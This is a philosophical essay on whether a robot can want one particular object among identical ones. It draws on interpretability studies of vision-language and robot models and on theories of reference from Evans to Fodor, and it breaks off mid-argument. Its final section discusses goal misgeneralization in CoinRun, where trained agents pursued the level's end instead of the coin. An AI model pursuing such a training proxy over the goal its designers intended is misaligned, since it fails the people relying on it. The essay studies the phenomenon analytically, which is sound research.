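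Later experiments found a similar use of position in other models, and traced where it comes from. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, studied 11 models and looked at the activations for an object's name in the question. They placed each object at every point of a four-by-four grid and subtracted the average for that object, which left the part that depends on place:

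ID(i, j) = average over objects of [activations with the object at (i, j) − average over all places]

Steering the activations towards the ID for a different place reversed the model's answer about left and right in about 64% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same size. Video models had similar codes for when something happens.

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined five models and found that most of the information about the order of objects comes from the vision encoder, the part that processes the picture before the language model receives it. This information is in the patches that show the objects and also extends across the background in strips. Swapping the patches of two coloured squares reliably changed the answer only when the researchers swapped the strips too. When they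 removed the order information from both the squares and the background, the language model built a weaker version of it in its middle layers. On photographs of everyday scenes, strengthening the original signal corrected up to 55% of one model's mistakes, compared with 13% for random changes.

A model may represent an object outside the image patches that show it. An engineer who looked for a robot's representation of mug A only in those patches could therefore miss much of what distinguishes it from mug B. If activation patching has no effect, the researchers may have patched too few activations, and the model may still use the information.

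### A goal in a grid

Finding the word "tea" in a list or naming the colour of a square does not require wanting anything, so a study of goals needs a system that acts. Some researchers have used small agents trained on mazes or coins, whose goals raise a separate question about their training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, whose goal was given in words. The model received a grid written as text, with symbols for walls, the agent and the goal square, and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

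The researchers trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. The probe used the activations and each square's coordinates to classify the square as agent, goal, wall or empty. A small neural network classified up to 76% of the squares correctly, compared with 39% for a linear probe on grids of the same size. The probe labelled the true goal square as the goal in 83 to 99% of cases, but it often gave neighbouring squares the same label. Its single best guess for the goal's location was on average less than two steps away, even on the largest grids.

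After the model had reasoned about its move, the share of correct squares in the map fell from 75% to 60%. Another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, although longer sequences of moves were slightly easier to read before the reasoning. The activations seem to shift from encoding where things are to encoding what to do next, much as the mug robot goes from coding a place on the counter to coding what is in its gripper.

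This does not mean that the model lost its goal, because a language model can access the grid in its prompt at any time, whatever its latest activations hold. The prompt also included the instruction, at every step, to reach the square marked G, a description that fits only one square and does not change. The agent therefore had a stable description of its goal throughout, which gave it an advantage over Ann's robot. The study shows that the format of a goal can change within one task, but it does not show that an agent can pursue a particular thing without a stable description of it.

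Arghal and colleagues also checked the model's moves against the map decoded by the probe. On average, 82.5% of the moves were the best available on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the map, and the researchers conclude that many failures come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but these results don't establish it. In a fairly open grid, two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so some mistakes would count as correct on a wrong map by chance. The moves also fit the real grid better than the map, at about 87%. The researchers suggest this is because they had reduced an imprecise map to one location for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate locations, the fit rose above that of the real grid, but allowing more candidates also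 makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

One variant of the task contained a key and no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs. It rarely made a wrong move, but 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. In another variant, two equally short paths led to the goal, and the model took the one with the key about two thirds of the time. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. The prompt may have contributed, since it explained how keys open doors even when there was no door.

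In the thin sense of "want", this is some evidence that the model had a weak want that nobody gave it, but not that it wanted a particular key. Each grid had only one key, so the model would have moved the same way if it had been drawn to keys in general. The same limitation applies to the goal square. To separate Quine's two senses, an experiment would need at least two keys or two goals that the model could not tell apart by description, and would have to test whether the model kept pursuing the same one when they moved.

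### What a probe can miss

A probe learns to recover information that the researchers already have. Its success shows that the activations contain something related to that information, but the model may not use it. If the probe is itself a neural network, it may also compute part of the answer itself, by combining scattered clues in a way that the model never does. This is a reasonable worry about the grid study, given the large gap between the two map probes. For the plans, the researchers checked by making the probe larger. The largest probe was not consistently the best, so it was probably not solving the maze itself.

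Patching is a more direct test of what a model uses. Arghal and colleagues prepared pairs of grids in which the agent or the goal was in a different place, so that the right move differed, and copied activations from one run into the other. They patched single layers 456 times, in both directions and at four places in the text, including those they had probed, and the move never changed. It did change when they patched all layers at once, at either the grid tokens or the token just before the answer. But replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is not very different from giving it the other grid.

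The failure at single layers could mean that the model doesn't use the map that the probe reads, or that it uses the map but holds the same information in so many layers that changing one makes no difference. Arghal and colleagues favour the second explanation, and Cui and colleagues' results with the strips show that a patch can fail because it covers too little. Still, the evidence for the map is weaker than the evidence for binding IDs, where changing the marker changed the answer in the predicted way. Even when a patch succeeds, more than one account of the mechanism may fit the result.

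In robot models, internal representations and actions can mismatch in both directions. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), probes could recover the connection between an instruction and the scene more than 99% of the time even though the robots acted wrongly, so the fault had to lie between the representation and the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found something like the reverse in GR00T N1.7. Changing a direction word in the instruction altered the model's internal representation comparatively little but its movements a great deal. Someone who measured only the representation would have thought the word unimportant.

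### From the instruction to the arm

The trained models closest to Ann's robot are vision-language-action models. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) reports more than 775,000 patches in three of them, π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. Each model has one part that processes pictures and words and another, the action expert, that produces the movements. In each patch, the researchers copied activations from one run into another. For example, one run had the instruction to pick up a banana and the other to pick up an apple, with the positions of the two fruits swapped between runs. The researchers then measured how far the arm's planned path shifted towards the other object.

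In the early and middle layers, the activations for the noun determine which object the arm goes for. Later layers encode the object's location, mostly in the activations for other words in the text, and patching those activations redirects the arm. The action expert gets most of the information it uses from one to three neighbouring layers at this later stage. A version of MolmoBot whose action expert could read only 3 of the 36 layers succeeded in 46.7% of simulated tasks, against 46.9% for the original. The model's representation of the object thus changes from its kind to its location before the arm moves.

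*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that MolmoBot also changes how it represents the distance between its gripper and the target as the gripper approaches. It has a coarse code for distances of 15 to 70 centimetres and a fine code for anything nearer, and the two are almost unrelated. As the gripper gets close, the coarse code stops varying and the fine one takes over. Erasing the coarse code stopped a probe from reading the longer distances but not the short ones, and erasing the fine code had the opposite effect. The robot therefore changes its code for one target during one task, but the code represents how far away the target is, not which object it is. The erasing also affected only what a probe could read, which, as the paper points out, need not be what the robot uses.

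If Ann asked such a robot for "the mug", the noun would fit A and B equally well, so only A's location could make it the target, and perhaps only for a moment. The patching study describes each model as computing its next movements from the pictures, the instruction and the state of the arm, and tested it only at the first step of each task. That description includes no record of which mug the arm was reaching for a second ago. The arm might keep reaching for A just because it is closer to A, and switch to B if someone slid B in front of the gripper. Lee, Mo and Han had to add a separate tracker to keep their model on the right cup.

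## The argument that wanting an object requires knowing which object it is

A robot that picks out mug A only by where it stands, and only for a moment, seems not to know which mug it is after. This suggests an argument that the robot cannot want A at all:

1. To want a particular object, a system must be able to think of that object.
2. To think of an object, it must know which object it is.
3. To know which object it is, it must have a description or an ability that identifies the object and that lasts.
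4. Ann's robot has no such description or ability.
5. Therefore mug A is not such that the robot wants to bring it.

The conclusion follows only if "think of" means the same in the first premise as in the second, and it may not. In a weak sense, a system thinks of an object whenever it uses an internal state that stands for that object. In a stronger sense, thinking of an object requires concepts that the thinker can combine into many different beliefs, questions and wishes. If "want" has its thin sense, the first premise is plausible only if "think of" has its weak sense. But the philosophers who defended the second and third premises mostly had the stronger sense in mind.

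### Wanting to see Mr. X

Ordinary talk seems to offer counterexamples even to the first premise. A visitor comes into an office to complain about something, and the receptionist says, "Then you want to see Mr. X." The visitor may never have heard of Mr. X and may have expected only to fill in a form. The example comes from Gareth Evans, whose book *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) contains the fullest defence of the second premise. According to *Understanding Evans* (Grush 2018), the receptionist knows what the visitor is trying to do and that seeing Mr. X will achieve it. This makes it almost irresistible to credit the visitor with a desire to see Mr. X, whether or not the visitor can have one.

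The same explanation applies to Sosa's officer, who "wants" Smith to go first without knowing who Smith is. If Mr. X retired and Ms. Y took over complaints, the receptionist could just as correctly say that the visitor wanted to see Ms. Y, although nothing about the visitor had changed.

Grush suggests we do the same with animals. Suppose scouts from a bee colony find a good hollow log, and experimenters replace it with a similar one before the colony moves. The bees settle in the replacement, but it would be natural to say they wanted to move to the original. People who saw Ann point at A will find it just as natural to say her robot wants A. If Evans is right about why such reports sound true, then their sounding true is only weak evidence that they are true, and Mr. X gives us no good reason to reject the first premise.

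### Russell's Principle and the two steel balls

Evans called the second premise Russell's Principle, after Bertrand Russell. It holds that people can think of an object only if they know which object they are thinking of. Evans took this to mean that they can distinguish the object from all other things. He said they could do this by perceiving it now, by being able to recognise it if they met it again, or by knowing facts that are true of it alone.

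Evans argued against what he called the photograph model. A photograph shows one identical twin and not the other only because that twin stood in front of the camera. According to the model, a thought is likewise about whatever object caused it in the right way, even if the thinker could not tell that object from others. Evans agreed that many thoughts need a causal link to their object but denied that the link is enough.

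One of Evans's examples is similar to Ann's kitchen. Someone has seen two indistinguishable steel balls and now remembers only one of them. Nothing he remembers distinguishes that ball from the other, so Evans concluded that he cannot think of it in particular. Evans assumed that it would not occur to the person to think of it as "the ball that this memory comes from". Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, draws the opposite conclusion. According to common sense, the person is thinking of the ball he remembers, and the fact that he remembers only that ball connects him with it and not with the other. Evans also requires him to know and appreciate such a fact, but Sainsbury sees no justification for this requirement.

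Evans replied that when people remember something, they generally mean to think of whatever the memory came from. We know this, so we interpret them as succeeding, just as the receptionist credits the visitor with wanting to see Mr. X. This would explain why the photograph model seems right about the steel balls, but it does not show that the model is wrong. To show that, Evans needs a further reason to believe Russell's Principle.

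### The Generality Constraint

The further reason comes from Evans's Generality Constraint. Evans held that someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for any property G they have a conception of, and that *b* is F, for any other suitable object *b*.

Grush illustrates it with the predicate "has mass". You might introduce it to someone by having them lift something heavy. If they will only apply it to things they can see, they have not understood it, because they cannot grasp the thought that an electron has mass. To understand a predicate fully, Evans thought, you have to know what distinguishes one object of the relevant kind from another. Numbers differ by their place in the series of numbers, so someone who thought that numbers were just written shapes could make nothing of "is prime". Material objects differ by where they are at a time. A person who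 sees a statue and thinks of it as "this" must therefore know what it would be for an identity of the following form to be true:

this = the G at π, t

Here G is a kind of thing, π a place and t a time. The person doesn't need to know which place or time makes the identity true. Sainsbury objects that the condition can't explain how "this" comes to refer to its object, because nobody could understand the identity without already understanding "this".

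A robot can do something similar with simple geometry. Suppose that its camera gives mug A's displacement from the robot as *d*, and that the robot stands at *x* in the kitchen and has turned through an angle θ from the direction in which its map is drawn. The mug's position in the kitchen is then

p = x + R(θ)d

where R(θ) rotates the displacement to line it up with the map. If the program can calculate *p*, it can go from "ahead and left" to "the mug at *p* now". That identifies A by exactly the sort of fact that Evans regarded as basic, and it would stop being true as soon as A moved. So although Evans demanded a great deal of thinkers, he did not demand a description that goes on fitting the object. The word "lasts" in the third premise needs some other support.

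Whether the robot satisfies the Generality Constraint depends on the rest of its program. If the code "ahead and left" only steers the arm, the robot may be able to represent that what is in its gripper is wet but not that the object ahead and left is wet. It would then not be thinking of A by Evans's standard. But Chalmers's thermostat has no thoughts to recombine either, and it still has a goal in the weak sense. The constraint therefore limits only what counts as thinking in the strong sense, and the first premise is doubtful in that sense. An argument against the robot cannot use the weak sense to support the first premise and the strong sense to support the second.

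### Do we need an identifying description?

The third premise allows for either a description or an ability. An older theory, which goes back to Gottlob Frege and Russell, allowed only descriptions. On this theory, a name such as "Aristotle" refers to whoever fits the description that speakers associate with it. Saul Kripke attacked the theory in his lectures *Naming and Necessity* with cases of ignorance and error. Many people can say only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist, which is true of plenty of others, but they still refer to Feynman when they use his name. In Kripke's best-known case of error, a speaker has heard only that Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If a man named Schmidt had really done the work, the description would fit Schmidt, but the speaker would still be referring to Gödel.

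Evans replied that these speakers may *say* something about Feynman without being able to *think* it. We can say things we do not understand, for instance by repeating a foreign sentence after being told when to use it. But Sainsbury points out that this distinction is odd in ordinary cases. After a first lecture on David Hume, some students might be able to use his name without knowing anything that identifies him. Evans would have to separate the essays that express thoughts about Hume from those that only refer to him, which nobody could do.

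Sainsbury also argues that Kripke's speaker can easily satisfy Russell's Principle. The speaker might say that if Feynman were the person in front of him now, he would ask to attend some of Feynman's lectures. He seems to know what it would be for "Feynman is the person in front of me now" to be true. If that is enough, the principle rules out very little. Otherwise, Evans must explain what is missing, and he admitted that he had no general account of what it is to know what would make a proposition true.

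None of this gives Ann's robot a way to refer to A, because Kripke's speakers picked up their names from other people and the robot has no name for the mug. A case from Keith Donnellan is more useful. At a party, someone sees a woman drinking water from a martini glass and makes a remark about "the man drinking a martini". The description is wrong about her sex and her drink, but the speaker is clearly thinking of her, even if a man out of sight is drinking a martini. Evans could accept this, because the speaker can see where she is. Similarly, if the robot's software miscoded A as "the bowl ahead", the arm could still follow A.

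### The shortest spy

Some descriptions fit exactly one object but still do not seem to give us a thought about that object. Suppose Ralph believes that there are finitely many spies and that no two are the same height. He can infer that the shortest spy is a spy. Kaplan denied that this gives Ralph a belief about a particular person, in the sense that would interest the FBI.

To separate this case from Ralph's belief about the man in the brown hat, Kaplan restricted the names and descriptions that can relate a thinker to an object. Applied to wanting, the analysis is roughly:

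A is such that *s* wants to bring it if and only if ∃α [R(α, A, *s*) ∧ *s* wants to bring α]

R(α, A, *s*) holds only if the name or description α meets three conditions. It must denote A. It must be *of* A, meaning that A played the right part in how *s* came to have α, as a sitter does for a portrait. It must also be vivid, meaning that α has a substantial place in how *s* pictures the world. "The shortest spy" denotes someone, but it is neither of that person in Kaplan's sense nor vivid.

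Once the robot's camera is on A, the code "the object ahead and left" denotes A and is of A. It is hard to say whether the code is vivid, since Kaplan meant vividness for people who have a whole story about the individuals in their lives. But more detail would not help the robot, because a perfect image of A would be an equally good image of B. Only the causal condition could connect the image with A and not B. Kaplan's analysis also doesn't require that *s* keep the same α from one moment to the next.

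Other philosophers removed the restriction. Roderick Chisholm, Sosa and Lynne Rudder Baker defended unrestricted exportation, which allows any description that fits something to move out of the report of an attitude:

The robot wants to bring the object nearest the sink. Mug A is the object nearest the sink. Therefore, mug A is an object that the robot wants to bring.

This makes the third premise easy to reject, but it also makes the report that the robot wants A much less interesting. A robot shut in a cupboard and told to bring whatever stands nearest the sink would also want A. Ann could make it want B instead by rearranging the counter, and the robot would detect nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that unrestricted exportation also fits badly with the intuition that Brenda, who has seen Bill, is in an importantly different state of mind from Sally, who has not.

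John Hawthorne and David Manley argued in *The Reference Book* (2012) that thinking of a particular object does not require acquaintance with it, meaning some special causal or perceptual relation to it. Someone who agrees need not export every description, since they could still require a representation that works like a name. But such representations are easy to create. Chrisley recounts in *Singular Terms and Reference* that Evans introduced "Julius" as a name for whoever invented the zip. If a name like that were enough, a robot in its cupboard could introduce a label for whatever stands nearest the sink at noon, and would then have a want about A before it had any contact with A. Some philosophers may accept this. But Ann's robot has no name-like representation of A unless it has an index underneath its descriptions, so dropping the acquaintance requirement would not by itself make the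 report about the robot true.

### Locating an object and keeping track of it

Evans's examples support the robot's case more than his principle might suggest. Someone who hears a beetle eating away inside a beam may not know exactly where it is, but can home in on it. Someone who feels a tug on a fishing line can find what is pulling. Neither has to form a description such as "the one at the end of my line", because the practical ability to locate the thing already connects their thought with it. Evans said the same of someone wearing prisms that shift everything to one side, who has an effective way to find an object as long as they keep an eye on it. By contrast, someone who sees a footballer on television usually can't locate the player just by watching, and Evans thought that this viewer needs a hidden description like "the person this picture comes from".

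A robot with a badly calibrated camera is in much the same position as the person with the prisms. If its program calculates one path from the first image and doesn't check later ones, the gripper will close on empty air or on the wrong mug. The arm will reach A despite the error if the program keeps comparing the positions of the gripper and the mug in the image. Only this second program gives the robot a practical ability to locate A.

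John Campbell constructed a harder case. Tomato A is hidden behind a tilted mirror, which makes an identical tomato B appear to be where A is. The viewer does not suspect the mirror is there. Campbell thought that the viewer can think of B as "that tomato", and that Evans would have to deny this because the viewer is wrong about where B is. Grush replies that it matters only whether the viewer could find out where B is, and that the viewer would soon discover the mirror through ordinary skills such as moving their head. He still regards the case as borderline.

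On this account, the robot has to be able to tell A from the other things around it as they are actually arranged, and it does so by A's place. So it is no objection that the robot would have gone through the same internal states if B had stood where A stood. Similarly, someone looking at one of two identical twins can think of the twin in front of them, even though they would have had the same experience if the twins had changed places.

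The third premise could still be true for another reason. A want usually takes time to fulfil, so the robot must locate A now and still want A when it gets to the table. Evans answered this too. Frege had observed that to repeat today what we said yesterday using the word "today", we have to say "yesterday". Evans concluded that to keep hold of a thought "we must run to keep still", and that the same thought can persist while the way of expressing it changes.

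Prosser (2005), in *Cognitive Dynamics and Indexicals*, finds a gap in Evans's main argument for this. Evans pointed out that nobody can think of a place as "here" without being disposed to think of it as "there" after moving away. That shows only that the two ways of thinking depend on each other, not that they are the same. Prosser offers a better argument:

1. Smith believes that Jones fell in love while standing *here*.
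2. Smith walks away, keeps track of the place, and now believes that Jones fell in love while standing *there*.
3. Smith did not infer this from "here is there", because the place stopped being "here" when it became "there".
4. Nor did Smith infer it from "the place I called 'here' is the place I now call 'there'". People don't normally make such inferences as they walk, and each inference would need another to connect its own uses of "there".
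5. So Smith must have kept one way of thinking of the place throughout, which is why the belief about Jones stayed attached to it.

If Prosser is right, a system can keep track of an object without recording that its different codes describe the same one. The mug robot's lack of such a record is then no reason to deny that it wants one mug throughout. We should check instead whether information about the mug carries over when the code changes. Suppose the robot notices at the counter that A is full. If the program then keeps the gripper level, without checking again and without matching the old code to the new one, that information has carried over, as it would not in a program that works everything out afresh from each image.

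Prosser also raises a difficulty for Evans. "A bear is about to attack me" gives me a reason to curl up and keep still, whereas "a bear is about to attack you" gives me a reason to run for help. Similarly, people take an umbrella because they believe it is rainy now, not because they believe it was rainy earlier. Beliefs that lead to different actions can't be the same in every respect. Prosser therefore treats words like "here" as having two parts, roughly "that place, where I am". The first part can persist while the second changes. The robot's codes would then be more like "that one, ahead and left" and "that one, in the gripper". They would guide the arm differently, as they should, and an index could supply the "that one".

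This sort of tracking may be all that connects a thinker with an object. Prosser's example is a spot on a featureless hillside. Someone thinks it is foggy there, walks to the spot without taking their eyes off it, and finds that the fog has gone. If they had looked away, they might never have found the spot again. They had no lasting description of it and no ability to recognise it, but it seems wrong to say they could not think of it.

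### What a dog believes

Philosophers have had much the same argument about animals. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, describes a dog, Fido, who sees his master bury a meaty bone in the yard and goes to dig it up. The natural explanation is that Fido believes a meaty bone is buried in the yard and wants to get it. Yet Fido has no beliefs about what bones do in a body. He would ignore the tiny bones of the middle ear and couldn't tell a real bone from a plastic one covered in flavoured soy protein. We would not attribute beliefs about bones to a person this ignorant about them, and the same goes for meat, yards and burying, so it seems that we cannot say what Fido believes.

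Davidson drew on a similar story from Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak tree, but at the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this and stands with its paws against the oak. We might say that it believes the cat is up the oak, or that it believes the small furry thing is up the tallest thing in the yard. Davidson argued that nothing in the dog's behaviour could favour one of these descriptions over the rest.

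David Armstrong replied that we don't need to choose. When we say that the dog believes his master is at the door, we report a belief of the form R(*a*, *b*). The dog has some concept *a* that picks out the person we call his master and some concept *b* that picks out the door, and we leave open what those concepts are. Our report is de re, so we may use any correct description of the man and the door.

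Stich objected first that ordinary de re reports do not allow as much substitution as Armstrong needs. In "the department chairman is going to audit Jones's class", we may replace "the department chairman" with another description of the same person, but we may not replace "is going to audit Jones's class" with "has witnessed the birth of a giant panda in captivity", even if both are true of exactly the same people. Armstrong has to allow this second kind of replacement, since the dog lacks our concept of being at a place as well as our concept of a door. Stich also objected that Armstrong assumes there is an exact statement of the dog's belief, which psychologists might discover. They might list every shape, smell and texture that makes Fido treat something as a bone, but it would be absurd to say that Fido believes there is an object with a particular chemical composition in front of him.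 Stich concluded that whether animals have beliefs is moot, and quoted his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." In *A Content Theory of Belief*, he later held that the same report can be true in one conversation and false in another.

Stich's objection about predicates has less force against "mug A is such that the robot wants to bring it". Only the description of the mug has to be replaceable, and in the thin sense of "want" the robot needs only a state that tends to result in its bringing the mug, not our concept of bringing. We can also read the robot's codes in its program, without waiting for psychologists to discover them. But Armstrong's dog has an advantage over the robot, because it can recognise its master by smell after a week apart, so its concept *a* goes on picking out the same man. Armstrong's reply shows that we can report which object a belief is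 about without saying how the believer represents it, but not that the believer could have the belief with no lasting way to pick out the object.

Another of Davidson's arguments threatens even de re reports. Davidson held that for a belief to be about something, the believer must have "endless true beliefs" about it. Unless Fido believes that cats are solid, persisting, living things, we have no right to say that his belief is about a cat rather than the surface of a cat or a stage in its history. Davidson doubted that we could ever have grounds for attributing such general beliefs to a creature without speech. The mug robot, which represents almost nothing about mugs, would fall even further short of this requirement than Fido. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* points out, the argument seems to prove too much, because no two people share all their background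 beliefs about a subject, so on a strict version of this view no two people could have beliefs about the same thing. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, reject Davidson's and Stich's arguments for making human belief more intellectual than it is and so setting the standard for animals too high.

### Which robots the argument counts against

The argument fails if it requires a lasting description. Ann's robot has none, but the person at the party and the walker on the hillside may have none either, and they can still think of what they see. Requiring the ability to recognise A later would be equally unreasonable. Ann herself could point at A and want it even if she couldn't tell it from B after looking away.

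The argument is stronger if it requires only the ability to locate A and keep track of it. A robot has that ability throughout the errand if its tracker stays locked on to A and its program carries information about A from one code to the next, so the fourth premise is false of it. If the program instead searches each new image for a mug in roughly the right place, the robot can only find some mug there. If Ann slid B into A's place, the robot would switch to B without interruption. The fourth premise is true of this robot, and the argument gives a good reason to deny that it wants A throughout the errand, although it may have a series of brief wants about whichever mug it is reaching for.

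The same robot can pass the test at one time and fail it at another. While it is in the hall and has only the code "the object nearest the sink", its relation to A may be no better than Ralph's to the shortest spy. Once its camera has found A, it can do what Evans required. But if it puts A down next to B to open a door, and its tracker loses both mugs, it has no description that fits only A and cannot find A again. If anything still makes A the mug it wants, it can only be the robot's past dealings with A. The robot is then in the same position as the person who remembers one of two steel balls.

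## Whether causal history and training can fix the object of a want

Even after the robot has lost track of both mugs, they differ in their history with it, because Ann pointed at A, the camera recorded A and the gripper held A. According to externalism about reference, such facts outside a system help determine what its states refer to, even when the system cannot describe or detect them. If externalism is right, the robot may want a particular mug that it can no longer pick out.

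Externalists disagree about which outside facts help fix the object of a want. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, survey the main theories of mental representation. Some appeal to what caused a state, some to the information it carries, and some to the function that evolution or training gave it. These theories do not all imply the same answer about the mug.

### Causes

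On a causal theory, a state represents the thing that caused it in the right way, as in the photograph model that Evans rejected. Light from mug A reaches the robot's camera and causes its program to write "the object ahead and left". Mug B has no role in causing this, so the phrase refers to A, however alike the mugs are. If B had been in A's place, the robot would have wanted B.

Suppose somebody secretly replaces A with B while the camera points at the floor. The next code comes from B alone. If only the latest cause counts, the robot now wants B, and bringing B would fulfil that want. If the cause that started the errand counts, the robot still wants A and is about to make a mistake. Most people would probably say it is making a mistake, but causes alone do not explain why the earlier one should count.

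According to Evans, whose view Koch (2025) summarises in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that the speaker associates with it. Suppose a robot keeps a file on its mug, with forty readings of A's temperature and contents, and starts adding readings of B after the swap. The file remains about A for a while, then has no dominant source, and finally is about B. Ann's robot keeps no such file, so soon after the swap it holds no information that came from A, and by Evans's standard it would want B.

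### Information

Fred Dretske defined information by probability. A state *s* carries the information that *p* if *p* is certain given *s* and some background conditions *k*, for instance that the camera works:

P(p | s, k) = 1

Other philosophers require only that *s* make *p* more probable. On either requirement, a camera gives the robot very little information about which of two identical mugs it faces. Suppose mug A is on the left on half of all mornings and mug B on the other half, and the robot always goes for the mug on the left. Given the robot's code, the probability that the mug on the left is A is 1/2, the same as before the robot looked.

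Ann's robot does better because Ann remembers where she left her mug and points at it, whichever side it is on. If she never makes a mistake, the probability that A is at the place the robot first codes is 1. Her pointing has put information into the code that the camera could not have supplied, even though the robot keeps no record of the pointing.

After the secret swap, the code is still active, but it no longer carries the information that A is there, because A is gone and a state cannot carry false information. Dretske therefore needed another way to allow for error, and tied what a state represents to the information it carried by the end of a learning period. A robot that had fetched the same mug every morning for a year might have had such a period, but Ann's robot formed its code a minute ago. Dretske's account thus gives no clear reason to say that her robot wrongly represents B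 as A after the swap.

### Functions

Teleosemantic theories explain what a state represents by its function, and usually explain the function by what natural selection favoured. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving things, and toads with these states caught more flies. Karen Neander concluded that the states represent small, dark, moving things. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can take the place of evolution, since it keeps the weight changes that reduce a network's error. They think it makes no difference that mutations are random while changes in training are not, because both processes set a standard for success and failure.

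Selection works on kinds of thing, so it doesn't easily explain a want for mug A in particular. No single fly shaped the toad's eyes, and nobody trained Ann's robot by rewarding it for bringing A. Ruth Millikan, who developed one of the first teleosemantic theories, showed how a general function can give rise to a particular one. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the animal sits on. If the chameleon sits on a leaf of a shade no chameleon has met before, its skin then has the function of turning that shade. Similarly, a tracker may have the function of staying with whatever it locks on to. Once it locked on to A, it would then have the function of staying with A.

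This account explains the swap well. If the tracker switches from A to B, it has failed to perform its function, and the robot is carrying the wrong mug. Pylyshyn defined a visual object as whatever the index stays with, so under his definition the switch could not count as an error.

The verdict is different for a robot that searches each new image for a mug in roughly the right place. Its codes have only the function of finding a mug there, and they do this equally well with B. If the engineers meant the robot as a whole to bring the mug its owner points at, the robot has still failed when it brings B. But a machine can have a function that none of its internal representations has. A taxi may have the job of taking one particular passenger home, even though nothing in its engine represents the passenger.

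### The disjunction problem

A causal theory has to allow for mistakes. A, B or a plastic toy might set off the robot's code for a mug. If the code represents whatever can set it off, it represents "A or B or a plastic toy", and the robot can never misidentify anything. The toy would also satisfy any want built on that code. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

Dennis Stampe replied that a state represents what would cause it in optimal conditions, meaning those in which the mechanisms that produce it work properly. This could rule out a plastic toy that fools the camera only in poor light. But B would trigger the code even in perfect light with a perfect camera, so ruling out B also requires something about the history of this errand.

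Jerry Fodor's reply used what he called asymmetric dependence. Mules painted to look like zebras can make someone think "zebra", but only because zebras do. If zebras stopped causing the thought, painted mules would stop too, but if painted mules stopped, zebras would go on causing it. The thought therefore represents zebras. The same test would exclude the plastic toy, which sets off the robot's code only because it looks like a mug. It does not exclude B, because any change to the program that stopped either A or B from setting off the code would stop the other as well. By Fodor's test, the robot's code therefore represents mugs in general.

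A tracker does not restore the asymmetry that Fodor's theory requires, because the theory concerns lawlike connections between kinds of thing and kinds of thought. After the swap, the tracker is on B only because it was on A before, whereas its being on A never depended on its having been on B. But this is a dependence between two particular events, and anyone who relies on it has gone back to saying that the earlier cause fixes the object of the want.

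A similar problem, about depth, is which link in the causal chain the code refers to. A factory made the mug, the mug reflects light, the light makes a pattern on the camera's sensor, and the pattern leads to the code. To explain why the code refers to the mug and not to the pattern, Dretske pointed out that many different patterns lead to the same code. As the arm approaches, the mug's image shifts and grows, so the code makes it highly probable that there is a mug but not that there is any one pattern. The code might still represent "one of the patterns that mugs make", but in the case of a want, the robot's behaviour helps to exclude this. A robot that wanted only such a pattern could stop when someone held up a photograph of a mug, whereas this one continues until its gripper closes on something. The factory is easier to exclude, because the code changes with the mug's position and not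 with the factory's.

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) describes a related difficulty. Externalists explain why people use "water" for H₂O by the part H₂O played in the word's history. This explains why "water" does not refer to a lookalike liquid that has never been on Earth, but not why it does not refer to oxygen, which was present wherever H₂O was. Similarly, the robot's history distinguishes A from B, which was never in front of the gripper, but not from A's handle or the ceramic A is made of, which were there whenever A was.

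### The coin at the end of the level

Ostertag's difficulty also arises for systems that get their goals from training. Langosco and colleagues gave a well-known demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where they trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agents learned by reinforcement, so training strengthened whatever tended to earn a reward, and only getting the coin earned one. The game generated 100,000 different training levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

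When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dealt with the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. People commonly say that the agent wanted to reach the end and not the coin. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much less common.

A causal theory does not settle what the agent wanted, because both the coin and the end of the level had caused its internal states throughout training. Nor does an informational theory. In the training levels, any state that made it certain that the end was near also made it certain that the coin was near:

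P(coin near | s) = P(end near | s) = 1

Teleosemantics seems more promising, because a function can belong to one of two things that always go together. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but natural selection favoured them for the pumping. Similarly, one might say that training favoured the agent's states for getting coins, because coins earned the reward. The agent would then want coins and be malfunctioning when it runs past one. But it is odd to call an agent incompetent at getting what it wants when it avoids every obstacle on its way to the end of the level. Neander's treatment of the toad also suggests a different answer. On her account, the toad's states represent the small, dark, moving things they respond to, although food is what helped toads survive. By analogy, the agent's states would represent the end of the level if that is what they respond to.

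The comparison with hearts has a further weakness. A heart that thumped without pumping would have killed the animal, so the pumping made a difference that the thumping did not. Suppose that the researchers had rewarded the agent for reaching the spot where the level ends, which in training was always where the coin lay. For every attempt τ in the training levels, the reward would have been the same:

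R_coin(τ) = R_end(τ)

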